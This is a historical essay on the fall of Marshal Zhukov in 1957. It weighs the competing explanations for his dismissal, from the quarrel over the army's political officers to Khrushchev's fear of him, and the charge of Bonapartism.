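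The printed text of the factory speech contains the call for a reckoning but no explicit demand for trials, which Deutscher took from reports from Moscow. Zhukov was attacking men the Central Committee had just condemned, with the kind of evidence he had used in June to help Khrushchev. But he had publicly gone beyond agreed policy, which a Presidium member was not supposed to do. His colleagues had reason to resent the speech and notice the crowds, but the speech does not show that he was trying to replace them.

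Zhukov's manner that summer made matters worse. Diplomats and journalists in Moscow thought he had grown cocky and behaved as though only Khrushchev ranked above him, and he gave the same impression in Yugoslavia. William Jorden of the *New York Times* heard that he had become unapproachable and even insulting to old comrades. Marshal Biryuzov, who commanded the air defences, told Moscow's party activists on 31 October that Zhukov ignored other people's opinions, seldom met military personnel, and tried to convince everyone that he was an outstanding man.

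Konev attacked the war record on which Zhukov's fame rested. He wrote that Zhukov, who was chief of the General Staff in June 1941, shared the blame with Stalin for the army's unreadiness. He gave Zhukov little credit for Stalingrad, said he had failed to destroy the enemy forces after the victory there, and accused him of hiding his mistakes in the assault on Berlin. He also rejected Zhukov's claim never to have lost a battle. Some of these criticisms were fair, particularly the one about 1941, and historians have since criticised the losses in the Berlin operation.

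Konev also had personal reasons to attack Zhukov. Zhukov had replaced him as commander of the Western Front in October 1941, after a disastrous defeat, and said he had saved Konev from a court martial. In 1945 the two had raced each other to Berlin. According to *The Fall of Zhukov*, Stalin knew of Konev's resentment and did his best to stir it up. Other military leaders snubbed Konev at the anniversary reception in November. CIA analysts attributed this to distaste for the venom of his article, not to support for Zhukov.

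*Pravda* also claimed that Zhukov had put his own ambitions above the party and the army and had "repeated his mistakes of 1946". The precedent was awkward because Stalin had punished Zhukov in 1946 partly for claiming too much credit for the victory, and Khrushchev had since denounced Stalin for taking that credit himself. By invoking 1946, the party endorsed Stalin's judgement of a man he had envied. Zhukov had rejected the charges in 1946, but this time he admitted his mistakes and, according to *Pravda*, even voted for his own expulsion from the Presidium. His vote shows that he submitted to party discipline, but he may not have believed the charges.

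### Adventurism

The Central Committee also called Zhukov politically deficient and inclined to "adventurism" in both his understanding of foreign policy and his leadership of the ministry. In Soviet usage the term covered any policy that could leave the country exposed, including one that was too conciliatory. The published resolution gave no example of his adventurism.

Bulganin later hinted at what the party meant by Zhukov's "adventurism". At an embassy reception in Moscow in July 1957, Zhukov had said he was prepared to open the whole Soviet Union to international inspection if this would contribute to a genuine disarmament agreement. One foreign guest understood that he expected other countries to do the same. Zhukov added that the Soviet forces numbered far fewer than four million, and that he would gladly publish the figure but Khrushchev and Bulganin did not agree. This embarrassed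 Khrushchev, who had avoided a question about the size of the forces in an American television interview released on 28 May by saying that he had not asked his defence minister for the figure, and had added that the government was always ready to answer. Six weeks after Zhukov's dismissal, the same guest asked Bulganin what "adventurism" meant. Bulganin talked at length about disarmament and ended by saying that some people in the Soviet Union advocated inspection and control, and that they were guilty of adventurism.

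CIA analysts considered this the best evidence of what the charge meant. They exaggerated when they wrote that no leading Soviet figure had previously implied that outsiders might inspect the country. In November 1956 the Soviet government had offered to discuss aerial inspection of a zone reaching 800 kilometres either side of the line between the blocs in Europe. Zhukov had gone further by speaking of inspection of the whole country, and he had revealed a disagreement among the leaders to a foreigner, but the idea itself did not contradict Soviet policy. Bulganin, who had sided with the anti-party group in June, also had good reason to echo Khrushchev's line.

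The other possible example of Zhukov's alleged adventurism is the crisis between Turkey and Syria. On the evening of Zhukov's dismissal, Khrushchev told a Western correspondent a fable about a humble little Jew named Pinya, who proved braver in danger than a burly anarchist. The CIA suggested that Khrushchev was Pinya and Zhukov the anarchist, and that Zhukov had urged caution over Syria. If this reading is right, the party accused Zhukov of adventurism when he had been more cautious than Khrushchev. Zhukov had spoken openly about how destructive nuclear war would be, and once said that censors had stopped one of his articles because its account of atomic weapons might frighten people.

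The charge may also have been useful abroad. On 29 October Khrushchev and Mikoyan appeared, smiling, at a Turkish embassy reception, and the Syrian crisis eased. No Soviet source connected Zhukov with the crisis, but CIA analysts thought it quite possible that the leaders were happy for Western observers to blame him for their own risky tactics.

At the plenum, Suslov and Khrushchev accused Zhukov of adventurism inside the ministry. They emphasized a sabotage school that he had set up without telling the Central Committee, and his proposal to put military men in charge of the security services. These two accusations came closest to alleging preparation for a coup, but the Central Committee left both out of the published resolution. The public heard more about his harshness. According to one report, he retired a General Staff colonel who was overweight and had missed physical training, and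 Khrushchev returned the man to duty after Zhukov's fall. An order on disciplinary procedures, issued in the spring of 1957, also lapsed because it was too severe. Such stories helped turn officers against Zhukov but had little to do with personal rule.

### How the charge became Bonapartism

In public, party leaders accused Zhukov of excluding the party and glorifying himself. They may have used the word "Bonapartism" among themselves, but it does not appear in the resolution of October 1957, or in the passages that foreign newspapers quoted from Konev's article, *Pravda*'s editorial or the speeches. Party leaders had labelled Molotov and his allies "anti-party". *Pravda* called Zhukov's behaviour un-party-like, but CIA analysts noted in 1959 that no senior official had accused him of "anti-party" motives.

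Western writers immediately compared Zhukov to Bonaparte. In *"Bonaparte" Ghost Haunting Moscow?*, datelined London, 3 November, Deutscher wrote that Bonaparte's ghost would go on haunting Moscow. He also compared Zhukov to General Charles de Gaulle, who was then out of power in France and returned to it seven months later. Deutscher, a former Polish Communist, used the idea of Bonapartism in its Marxist sense. He thought that a society unable to govern itself democratically would tend towards military leadership, and that it hardly mattered which general provided it. He described a former official of the Communist International, through which Moscow had directed foreign parties, who had spent 22 years in Soviet prisons and camps and now tried to convince him that military dictatorship would be good for the country. In his article on the Leningrad speech, Deutscher went further and wrote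 that Khrushchev had sensed the threat of a "Bonapartist" coup, but he gave no source for this.

Soviet officials later adopted the comparison to Bonaparte, though the date is uncertain. TIME's *The Fellow Traveler*, a 1960 profile of Malinovsky, states that he "was quick to denounce his old boss", Zhukov, as a "fresh-baked Bonaparte", but gives no date or occasion. If that is accurate, a Soviet leader was using the comparison by 1960 at the latest. Other accusers were still trying different labels. In January 1959 Marshal Vasily Chuikov accused Zhukov of "revisionism", meaning a departure from Marxist doctrine, but nobody seems to have taken up the charge.

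Within four years of Zhukov's removal, his accusers had added the anti-party label and a bid for power to the charges against him. At the party congress of October 1961, Malinovsky told the delegates that Zhukov had shown Bonapartist ambitions for personal power. General Filipp Golikov, who had replaced Zheltov as head of the Main Political Directorate, compared overbearing behaviour in the army to that of Prishibeyev, a bullying sergeant in a story by Anton Chekhov. The following year Kletskov wrote of Zhukov's "anti-party line and Bonapartist course" as an established fact.

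Nothing in the public record shows that new evidence had emerged in the meantime, but the political situation had changed. In January 1960 Khrushchev announced a cut of 1.2 million men in the armed forces, which would send 250,000 officers into civilian life, many of them to worse-paid jobs. Career officers disliked the plan, and Malinovsky had to defend it to them. Calling Zhukov a Bonaparte warned other commanders against opposing the party and justified Malinovsky's promotion.

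Later accounts can obscure when the charge of Bonapartism was made. *The Purge of Marshal Zhukov* (1963), an article in *Slavic Review*, lists "adventurism and Bonapartism" as the fourth official charge, drawing on the resolution, Konev's attack and subsequent statements. The list is accurate for 1957 to 1963 as a whole, but a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the Central Committee had already accused Zhukov of Bonapartism when it expelled him.

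Khrushchev made the strongest version of the accusation after he had lost power. In the second volume of his memoirs, which appeared in English in 1974, he recalled that members of the Presidium had come to him one after another, worried that Zhukov was heading for a military coup. He said the leaders had received information that Zhukov was voicing Bonapartist aspirations in conversations with commanders, and that they could not allow a South American kind of takeover. He did not name the commanders or say what Zhukov had told them. A commander who had heard Zhukov talk of taking power would have been the leaders' most damaging witness at the plenum, where several marshals were willing to denounce him. The leaders might have kept such reports out of the resolution to avoid advertising a split in the army, but that concern would have mattered less at the plenum, which was closed.

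## The case that Zhukov threatened no coup

Analysts and historians have offered two explanations for Zhukov's fall that do not require him to have wanted to rule the country. One is that he lost a quarrel over who ran the army's political workers, because he claimed a power that the party would not give any minister. The other is that Khrushchev removed a popular soldier who had saved him in June and might one day support someone else. Khrushchev's memoirs, by contrast, portray Zhukov as heading toward a coup.

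### The quarrel with Zheltov

In 1959, CIA analysts made the fullest case that Zhukov fell because of a quarrel over the Main Political Directorate. They thought the chief reason was his belief that he could run it as he saw fit, with the same authority he had over every other branch of his ministry. In their view, he took Zheltov's formal position as his deputy literally, and pressed his claim harder once he had a full vote in the Presidium.

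The analysts cited the ministry's record under Zhukov to show that he did not oppose political work as such. In September 1955 *Red Star* called for political information sessions at least three times a week, with compulsory attendance for enlisted men, and objected to units using the time for military training. This is weaker evidence than the analysts thought, because Zheltov's directorate probably supervised the military newspapers and the article may have reflected his views more than Zhukov's. A directive of March 1956 is better evidence because Zhukov signed it along with Zheltov. It gave every major command detailed instructions for teaching the troops the lessons of that year's party congress.

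A month later, at a national conference of the forces' political workers, Zhukov criticised Zheltov in front of Zheltov's own people. He complained that the directorate had not called its leading figures together for seven years to discuss their work, though Zheltov had been in charge for only about three of those years. Zhukov also described serious deficiencies in political training and "intolerable laxities" in discipline. He told political workers to stop judging units from reports and directing them from offices, and to spend more time with the troops. He thought the political sections were overstaffed and wanted the ordinary party organisations to do more.

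CIA analysts thought this last proposal would have shifted power as well as work, because a political officer could question a commander's decisions but a unit's party organisation could not. With fewer political officers and busier party organisations, the directorate would eventually have answered only to the ministry.

*The Fall of Zhukov*, by the émigré historian Boris Nicolaevsky, traces the campaign back to the winter before. It reports that in December 1955 and January 1956 party conferences throughout the armed forces, except the one in Kiev, passed resolutions criticising political work and asking that it serve battle-readiness. Nicolaevsky inferred that Zhukov had ordered the criticism. Zhukov could embarrass the directorate's leading figures in public but, as Nicolaevsky noticed, never managed to oust any of them.

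In March 1957 Zhukov publicly rebuked his deputy, Zheltov, for delaying a conference of outstanding servicemen. He had now humiliated Zheltov twice in eleven months, once before political workers and once before soldiers. CIA analysts concluded that he was either unable or unwilling to settle the dispute in private.

The August quarrel, in which Zhukov told Suslov to keep out of defence matters, was still unresolved when Zhukov left for Yugoslavia in October. By then, according to the CIA study, Zhukov had told Zheltov he would fire him. The *Daily Worker*'s correspondent wrote that Zheltov had protested to the Central Committee and that this had led to the October plenum.

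CIA analysts considered this threat decisive. If the minister could dismiss the party's chief representative in the armed forces, the representative would have to consider his own future whenever he reported something unwelcome. The party could not allow any minister this power, even one who sat in the Presidium.

Zhukov's threat to fire Zheltov also explained the timing. The leaders dismissed their most famous soldier during the Turkish crisis and less than two weeks before the revolution's fortieth anniversary, when they would have wanted to appear united. The analysts did not think Zhukov's arrogance was reason enough to do this, and they gave the charge of adventurism much less weight than the others. A minister about to fire the party's representative was a more urgent problem. When the Presidium had to judge between the two men, Zheltov had the advantage because he was a party official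 who had known many of its members for years, while Zhukov had spent the summer antagonising them.

The first of two difficulties with this explanation is uncertainty about what Zhukov threatened to do. The analysts wrote that he had threatened to remove Zheltov on his own authority, but by their own account Khrushchev told the Moscow Military District that Zhukov had petitioned for Zheltov's removal. A minister who petitions the leadership accepts that the decision is theirs. Zhukov may have done both, first asking and then losing patience. But Khrushchev gave the milder version even though he had good reason to describe Zhukov's conduct in the worst light.

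The other difficulty is that the leaders moved Zheltov too. Between 27 December 1957 and 10 January 1958 he left the directorate to head the Central Committee's administrative department, which approved appointments and supervised the security services. CIA analysts took the importance of this post as a sign that the leaders were satisfied with him, though they also suggested that the leaders may have blamed him for letting the quarrel get out of hand. If the leaders could spare Zheltov by January, they could have moved him in September, reprimanded Zhukov and kept them both. They may have decided against this because giving way to Zhukov would have conceded the principle of party control over the army, or they may have wanted him gone for another reason.

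### Zhukov's own defence

According to the transcript of the October plenum, Zhukov denied the main charge and reminded the committee that he had parted from the members of the Presidium as friends only three weeks earlier, before his trip, and that none of them had mentioned the faults they now condemned. This was a fair point, since most of that conduct dated from before June, when they had promoted him. But he can hardly have been as surprised as he claimed. If the reports of his August quarrel with Suslov are even roughly right, he knew that the party leaders objected to his treatment of Zheltov.

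Zhukov's memoirs, which stop in early 1946, contain no reply to the charges. Roberts (2014), in *An Autobiographical Pact*, explains that Zhukov wrote them largely to answer the attacks on his war record that began with Konev's article. Roberts warns that Zhukov glossed over his mistakes. Censors cut about 40,000 words before publication, mainly on the war and the purges of the 1930s, and Russian editions of the early 1990s restored them.

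Zhukov defended himself in private. In 1964 he wrote to Khrushchev and Mikoyan to protest against what he called systematic slander and deliberate distortion of his record. In his chapter on the struggles of the 1950s, he wrote that he had seen no way out of the June crisis except decisive action, by which he meant insisting that the Central Committee be called at once. On this account, he had used his position to put the question before the party's proper governing body, and had not tried to settle it himself. But Zhukov wrote this after Khrushchev had accused him of the opposite, so he had good reason to stress his respect for the committee.

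### The man who had saved Khrushchev

Even if Zhukov genuinely respected the Central Committee, Khrushchev could still have feared him. TIME made this argument most simply in its 1960 profile of Malinovsky, describing Khrushchev after June as "both grateful and apprehensive that a soldier should have such power." Roberts also writes that Zhukov's performance against Molotov made him a political threat in Khrushchev's eyes, although Zhukov had no such ambitions. He therefore regards the charge of undermining the party as a pretext. But Roberts is summarising Zhukov's career in a few sentences and gives no evidence for Khrushchev's state of mind.

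Some of that evidence comes from the memoirs of the KGB chairman, Serov, quoted in Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022), a study of the power struggles after Stalin and Mao. During the June crisis, Serov told Khrushchev and Zhukov that he would not hand over the KGB to anyone without a plenum's permission, and Zhukov added that he would not give up the Defence Ministry either. Khrushchev replied that the Presidium had the right to make that decision. When Khrushchev asked a few supporters whether he should fight back, Zhukov told him to stay in his post and offered to arrest his opponents, saying that everything was ready. Suslov asked what they would be charged with.

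Serov had his own part in the affair to justify, and people could easily have embellished the offer of arrests once Zhukov's role in June had become a legend. If the stories are roughly true, however, Khrushchev had learned that his defence minister did not think the Presidium alone could dismiss him and was prepared to arrest some of its members. Zhukov had said this out of loyalty to Khrushchev, but Torigian believes he was also playing a double game and had kept in touch with Khrushchev's opponents. Zhukov still gave up the ministry in October before any plenum had met.

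Zhukov was also open about how much Khrushchev owed him. On 2 July he told a meeting of ministry staff and the Moscow garrison that he had gained time for Khrushchev's side by raising the question of Malenkov, Kaganovich and Molotov's responsibility for abuses of power. Marshal Kirill Meretskov told the same audience that Zhukov had in effect set the direction of the plenum's debate. Khrushchev had just narrowly survived as First Secretary and would not have enjoyed hearing that his defence minister's subordinates were saying this.

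This explanation depends on Khrushchev believing that he owed his survival to Zhukov. Abramova gives Zhukov the key role, but if Brown is right that Furtseva played the leading part in rescuing him, Khrushchev owed Zhukov less. Khrushchev also dropped other people who had helped him, even though they had no troops. Serov lost the KGB in 1958, Aleksey Kirichenko, a Presidium member who had also backed Khrushchev in June, fell in 1960, and Furtseva lost her seat in the Presidium in 1961. But he took between one and four years to drop these three and only four months to drop Zhukov, so his habit of dropping allies does not explain the hurry.

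CIA analysts rejected the idea that Khrushchev saw Zhukov as a rival. They thought Khrushchev enjoyed having an internationally famous hero in his entourage. A Western diplomat had noticed that Zhukov deferred to Khrushchev and wore a look of "pride and almost adoration" in his company. But the same study gives good reason to distrust such impressions. In August 1945 General Dwight Eisenhower saw what he took for intimacy and cordiality between Stalin and Zhukov, yet within a year Stalin had sent Zhukov away to Odessa.

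The analysts also considered whether Khrushchev's opponents had forced Zhukov out to deprive him of an ally. They found no one in the leadership able to do it. Bulganin's part in June had discredited him, Voroshilov was too weak, and most of the others owed their places to Khrushchev. Khrushchev's opponents also would not have chosen Malinovsky as the new minister. Whichever motive mattered most, the decision was almost certainly Khrushchev's.

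### De-Stalinisation and the officers

Deutscher, writing within weeks of the dismissal, thought that Khrushchev feared Zhukov's policies as well as his power, and that they disagreed mainly over how far to go in undoing Stalin's legacy. He reported from Moscow sources that Zhukov had read aloud to the leaders letters to the Politburo from Grigory Zinoviev, Lev Kamenev and Nikolai Bukharin, old Bolsheviks whom Stalin had executed. This raised the question of clearing their names, which went further than Khrushchev wanted. After defeating Molotov, Khrushchev adopted much of his tough line abroad and halted de-Stalinisation at home, and Zhukov would no longer support him.

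Deutscher tied this to the mood of the officers. Many of them had not forgiven the purge of 1937, and they opposed a return to Stalin's methods of controlling the army. Beria's fall had weakened the political police, so Khrushchev had depended on the army's support, "a most uncomfortable position for him". Reports from the Soviet Union suggested that he had been trying for some months to restore some of the police's power. He had made little progress, so he turned to Zhukov's rivals among the marshals. In his article of 3 November, Deutscher added that the Central Committee still did not describe itself as united around Khrushchev, though it had described itself as united around Stalin within three years of Lenin's death. Khrushchev's position was not secure, so he could not ignore a more popular man.

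The archives support part of this case. Torigian shows that Khrushchev deliberately directed Zhukov's anger over the purge at his own rivals. On 25 April 1957 the Presidium posthumously restored party membership to Tukhachevsky and two other executed commanders, Iona Yakir and Ieronim Uborevich. Khrushchev asked the older members at the meeting to explain how they had decided to prosecute Yakir. Kaganovich answered that the leadership had received a report and taken decisions, and Zhukov said that they must get to the bottom of it. At the June plenum Zhukov read out Yakir's last letter to Stalin, on which Stalin, Molotov and Kaganovich had each written insults. Zhukov accused Molotov and Kaganovich of approving the execution of 38,679 people.

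Kaganovich then asked Khrushchev whether he too had signed papers for shootings in Ukraine. According to one former security officer, Serov had given Khrushchev the incriminating documents and destroyed those that would have compromised Khrushchev himself. This supports the strongest part of Deutscher's case, that a full reckoning threatened Khrushchev too, even if Zhukov was not targeting him.

Zhukov's interest in the purge was evidently sincere. In the 1960s, when he had nothing to gain, he wrote at length in his memoirs about the officers whom Stalin had destroyed and about his own fear of arrest. Censors reduced these pages to a few phrases about "unfounded arrests". But he also praised Stalin as a "splendid" supreme commander, which does not fit Deutscher's picture of a man determined to expose the whole record of Stalin's rule.

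Deutscher's account of the officers is less convincing. He described two groups, one around Zhukov that wanted reform and another around Marshal Vasilevsky that opposed liberalisation at home and conciliation abroad, and he thought Khrushchev had appealed to Vasilevsky's group. He named no source, and the division does not match the list of those who denounced Zhukov. Rokossovsky had spent more than two years in Stalin's prisons and had as much reason as anyone to want a reckoning with Stalin's crimes, yet he spoke against Zhukov at the plenum. Fear for their careers or old grievances against Zhukov explain the marshals' speeches better than their opinions of Stalin do.

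In *The Zhukov Affair Reconsidered* (1977), the political scientist Timothy Colton challenged the common view that the affair was a showdown between the army and the party as institutions. Nicolaevsky had taken that view in 1957, describing a bitter struggle between the military command and Khrushchev's party machine. The officers' behaviour supports Colton. In an institutional conflict, at least some senior commanders would probably have defended their minister, but the only open resistance that CIA analysts could identify came from a district commander who would not return from his holiday.

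### Judgements after 1991

The Russian state has since honoured Zhukov as a wartime commander without ruling on the charges against him, including that he had cut the party out of the army as minister. In May 1994 President Boris Yeltsin created an order and a medal in his name. A year later, for the fiftieth anniversary of the victory, Moscow put up a statue of him on horseback beside Red Square.

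Historians who have worked with the archives since 1991 tend to agree on how much Khrushchev needed Zhukov in June. They have less evidence about why he removed Zhukov in October, because he may have given his real reasons in conversations that nobody wrote down.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Both explanations could be true. Khrushchev may have been uneasy about Zhukov since June and found in Zheltov's complaint a respectable reason to act. A November 1957 TIME article suggested something similar, reporting that Khrushchev had felt ready to move only in early October. But the explanations lead to different expectations about what Zhukov did to the political officers, how strong his hold on the army was, and what the party did after his removal.

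If the quarrel over the directorate brought Zhukov down, we would expect his orders to have gone well beyond what the Central Committee had approved and to have taken real authority from the political officers. If Khrushchev was looking for a pretext, the cuts may have been modest, or the party may have accepted them until it needed a charge. A minister preparing a coup would have gone after the KGB's informers as well as the political officers, because either could have exposed him.

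Zhukov's popularity among the troops matters only to some of these explanations. The party could not have let even an unpopular minister dismiss Zheltov, so that quarrel would have ended the same way regardless. Khrushchev's fear of his ally makes sense only if he believed that enough officers would follow Zhukov to decide the next contest among the leaders. Zhukov would not have needed to be able to take power himself, because in June he had swung the outcome of the leadership contest without moving a tank. A coup would have required much more, including commanders who would send their units against the government and keep the plan secret.

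If the party's leaders were mainly worried about who controlled the directorate, they should have settled that question once Zhukov had gone, so that no later minister could threaten its chief. If they were mainly worried about Zhukov himself, they needed only a minister who depended on Khrushchev, and could then have let commanders recover much of the authority that Zhukov had wanted for them. Malinovsky remained minister until his death in 1967 and never received a seat in the Presidium, but this fits both explanations, because Khrushchev would have had reason to keep him out under either.

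## How far Zhukov cut back the political officers

Only some of Zhukov's changes to political work could have weakened party control, though his accusers counted all of them as attacks on it. The party controlled a commander by finding out what he was doing and then correcting or removing him. Zhukov could shorten a political lecture, or give it to a different officer, without interfering with this. He did interfere when he stopped party members from criticising their commander, and he would have done far more damage by stopping the political officers' reports or taking over the appointment of those officers.

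### Criticism at party meetings

Soon after he became minister in February 1955, Zhukov apparently issued a secret order that barred party meetings from criticising how commanders performed their service duties. CIA analysts did not quote the order, but knew of at least two later occasions when commanders cited something like it to silence political officers. Zhukov stated the rule openly in January 1956, at a party conference of the Moscow Military District. He condemned attempts at such criticism in the district and said the task was to "strengthen the authority of commanders in every way".

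The Russian phrase Zhukov used, *sluzhebnaya deyatelnost*, covers everything an officer does in his post. A commander could therefore claim protection for how he trained, housed and disciplined his men, as well as for his orders.

A year later, in January 1957, the head of the navy's Political Directorate, Komarov, explained how a party meeting should work under this rule. He was speaking to a conference of naval party secretaries, who had complained sharply about the lack of criticism. According to the printed proceedings, quoted by Kletskov, Komarov saw no benefit in criticising how officers carried out their service duties while the party was strengthening one-man command. If an officer was to blame for poor training or discipline, members should criticise the party bureau, the small committee that ran the unit's party organisation, and the officers in the room would draw their own conclusions.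 Komarov gave the example of a sailor who describes the failings of his section of the ship without mentioning his commander's orders. The commander hears him, puts things right and has no reason to take offence.

Kletskov objected that most party members in a unit were officers and that a party organisation might include only one or two sailors. If nobody could criticise an officer by name, the sailors were almost the only people left to criticise. He added that a party meeting could not pass a resolution obliging an officer to correct a fault.

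Komarov, a senior political officer, presented the restriction as the party's policy, not Zhukov's. He may have been giving in to Zhukov or have believed that the party leaders supported the restriction. Either way, Zhukov did not have to impose the rule on a political apparatus united against it.

Kletskov also described how commanders behaved in practice. In one regiment of the Transbaikal Military District, party members complained that the soldiers had no light in their barracks and nothing to do in the evenings. The commander replied that they were interfering in his service duties and walked out. At meetings after Zhukov's fall, party members in the Tallinn area accused a ship's captain of cancelling party and Komsomol meetings on his own authority. They also said that a battalion commander had arrived at a Komsomol meeting and, because nobody reported to him, repeatedly ordered everyone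 to stand up and sit down.

Kletskov chose these stories to discredit Zhukov, and there were surely overbearing officers before 1955. Nothing connects the two Tallinn officers with Zhukov's order. The Transbaikal case is better evidence, because the commander used the minister's own phrase to avoid a reasonable question about lighting.

### Political lessons for the troops

On 13 October 1955, *Red Star* announced the change that affected most soldiers. Political lessons would include many more military themes and spend more time on them. Each platoon leader, a junior officer in charge of a few dozen men, would teach his own soldiers and be responsible for their political education as well as their military training.

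Throughout 1956 the military press promoted this approach as a "unified process", in which instructors taught discipline, military courtesy, service traditions and Soviet patriotism together with practical military subjects. They spent less time on Marxism-Leninism, political economy and party history. According to the CIA study, the Main Political Directorate promised in November 1957 to more than double officers' classroom hours in political theory for the following year, and by 1959 the compulsory minimum was 50 hours a year. If both figures refer to the same lectures, officers under Zhukov had fewer than 25 hours a year, or about half an hour a week.

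Yet the ministry also demanded better political teaching. On 21 November 1955 Radio Volga, which the ministry ran for Soviet troops in East Germany, broadcast a long complaint that political workers taught too little about Soviet achievements in industry and farming, that few lecturers were qualified, and that the officers in charge of the lectures hardly ever gave one themselves, especially on party history or theory. The speaker said the ministry's new methods required all commanders and party organisations to supervise political training every day. The demand for more theory is hard to reconcile with a policy of teaching less of it, and may have come from Zheltov's staff.

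Zhukov's ministry also spent much time on the party congress of February 1956. A month beforehand, troops in all the services began intensive study of the draft five-year plan, and headquarters from the division upwards planned lessons on the congress agenda. In their joint directive of 13 March, Zhukov and Zheltov told the forces to use the study of the congress to strengthen one-man leadership, improve discipline and master weapons and equipment. Zhukov accepted political work in the barracks but wanted it to produce better soldiers.

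CIA analysts admitted that none of their examples of Zhukov's interest in political work concerned relations between commanders and political officers, the issue that brought him down. A defense minister could order more lectures on the party congress and still protect commanders from criticism.

The new lessons did little to hide a commander's behaviour from the party, but they could have mattered in a political crisis, when soldiers would have heard the party's position from a platoon leader who took his orders from the commander. Most officers belonged to the party or the Komsomol, which reduced the risk, but membership would not have settled what a lieutenant should do if his colonel and the Central Committee disagreed.

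### Military training and staff cuts

Zhukov also wanted political officers to understand the work of the men they supervised. In May 1955 the navy's newspaper, *Soviet Fleet*, wrote that all political workers must be experts in naval as well as political affairs. In March 1956 the ministry made tactical commanders personally responsible for their political workers' military training and told every major headquarters to report on its progress.

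Because the commander now also instructed the officer who was supposed to watch him, he gained some influence over him. But a political officer who understood gunnery could better tell whether a commander's excuses for poor shooting were genuine. The party had long wanted political workers with military skills. The 1942 decree that ended the commissar system, which appears in Seventeen Moments' *Abolition of Military Commissars*, ordered more transfers to command posts for commissars and political workers who had enough military training and experience of modern war, and gave political workers the same ranks and insignia as commanders. The party kept demanding military knowledge from political officers after Zhukov had gone, so the training cannot count as an attack on party control.

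In April 1956 Zhukov addressed the conference of political workers at which he criticised Zheltov. He told them that their bodies must strongly support commanders and protect the prestige of everyone in command, down to non-commissioned officers. He said that political propaganda bore no relation to the troops' practical problems and had to change in content and method. He wanted to free military thinking from a narrow-mindedness "born of the cult of the individual" that led people to quote authorities instead of analysing the facts. He borrowed the phrase from Khrushchev's attack on Stalin two months earlier. Zhukov also called for a major study of how the political bodies were organised and staffed, and for unsuitable workers to be replaced with more competent ones.

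The number of posts abolished as a result is uncertain. The CIA study's chapter on party control mentions Zhukov's plans to cut back the political officers but does not say how many posts were abolished or political schools closed. Kletskov's account of the offences condemned by the October plenum mentions neither. He had promised to protect military secrets by giving figures only as percentages, but a percentage would have been enough to show a drastic cut. His omission is a reason not to assume that the cuts were drastic, though it does not prove that Zhukov made none. The companies had lost their political officers before Zhukov became minister.

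### Appeals to the Central Committee

The charge that Zhukov cut political officers off from the Central Committee is more serious, because appealing over the minister's head was the army's most direct link with the party leadership. Kletskov wrote that Zhukov had tried to create conditions in which Communists and political workers in the army were in practice forbidden to approach the committee about anything. Kletskov cited no order, date or example of an officer punished for writing. The party statutes gave every member the right to address any party body, including the Central Committee, so Zhukov's accusers could easily have condemned a written ban.

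Even without a ban, fear of punishment might well have deterred officers from complaining about Zhukov to the Central Committee. Kletskov described a punishment that officers called the *troichatka*, or triple, which Zhukov normally imposed when a unit had serious failings or a grave incident. The officer lost his post and part of his rank, and the army discharged him. Nobody has shown how many officers kept quiet out of fear of this.

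### The Instructions of April 1957

On 27 April 1957 the Central Committee issued new instructions to the party organisations in the army and navy. It told them to work harder at rallying the troops around the party and the government, but it also stated that one-man command ruled out criticism of "the orders and commands of commanders" at party meetings. CIA analysts thought Zhukov had probably asked for the ban to have his position in writing, and that Khrushchev may have approved it to settle relations between the minister and the directorate.

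Zhukov seemed to have won, but the Central Committee's instructions gave him less than he had claimed. He had protected all of a commander's service duties, whereas the instructions protected only orders and commands. Zhukov could interpret the rule while it rested on a ministry order, but once it was in the Central Committee's instructions, the party leaders could interpret it without his consent.

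At first nobody seems to have acted on this difference. Shortly after the June plenum, however, the military press began to stress that all Communists had equal rights and duties whatever their rank, and that commanders should invite criticism as well as tolerate it. On 12 September *Red Star* printed an article by Major General Shmelov, head of the political directorate in the Far Eastern Military District, about a commander named Silantev who had called his subordinates out of a party meeting for no good reason. At a later meeting the party members criticised him sharply and reminded him that all were equal in the eyes of the party. Silantev could have argued that calling out his men was a command protected by the Instructions, but Shmelov treated it as a breach of party discipline and praised the members for speaking up.

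In the days before Zhukov's dismissal, party publications made explicit that the ban on criticism covered only the formal orders, written or spoken, that an officer gave strictly as commander. Party members could criticise the results of those orders, and anything the commander had done badly or neglected in training his unit.

### A failed gunnery test

An invented case shows how the three rules differ. In June, a colonel commanding a tank regiment orders his battalions to halve their firing practice so that the crews can prepare their vehicles for an inspection. He never visits the range and ignores reports that some of the gun sights are faulty. In August the regiment fails its gunnery test, and the party organisation meets to discuss the failure.

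| May a member criticise... | Zhukov's rule, from 1955 | The Instructions as written, April 1957 | The party's reading, October 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the order to halve firing practice? | No | No | No |
| the colonel for the poor results of that order? | No | Unclear | Yes |
| the colonel for ignoring the range and the faulty sights? | No | Yes, if read literally | Yes |
| the regiment's shooting, without naming an officer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

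Under Zhukov's rule, party members cannot criticise the colonel's training plans, inspections or repairs, because these are all service duties. They can still follow Komarov's advice and criticise the party bureau for taking too little interest in gunnery. The colonel may act on this indirect criticism, but he does not have to.

The wording of the Instructions leaves more room for criticism. It barred party members from criticising the order to halve firing practice, but not from criticising absence from the range or neglect of the sights, since neither was an order. Still, a captain who had heard for two years that service duties were off limits would have been brave to argue this in May 1957, when nobody in authority was doing so.

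By October he could safely say that the crews had had only half the practice they needed and that the colonel must answer for the result. He was still banned from criticising the order itself, but everyone at the meeting would have understood that he was doing so. The ban no longer protected the colonel from blame for an order's consequences.

The colonel could still lose his regiment under all three rules. His military superiors would learn the test result, and under Zhukov they might well have given him the triple punishment. Zhukov still held incompetent commanders responsible for failure, but he made them answer to their superiors, and ultimately to him, instead of to the party members in their own units. The party leaders had good reason to worry about this even if it improved the shooting, because an officer whose career depended only on the minister would think first of pleasing him.

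The colonel's political officer could also still describe the faulty sights in his regular report to the division's political section, even if the party meeting was not allowed to discuss them.

### Commanders' authority before 1955

The movement towards stronger commanders began before Zhukov. Its doctrine went back to Lenin, who argued that officials should discuss major questions together but that one person should carry out each decision and answer for it. Kletskov accepted this, and recalled that the party congress of 1919 had rejected a proposal to let party meetings in the army direct military operations by majority vote. Even Zhukov's accusers, then, wanted a commander to run his regiment, as long as he relied on the party organisation and listened to its criticism. Kletskov complained that under Zhukov one-man command had lost this party foundation.

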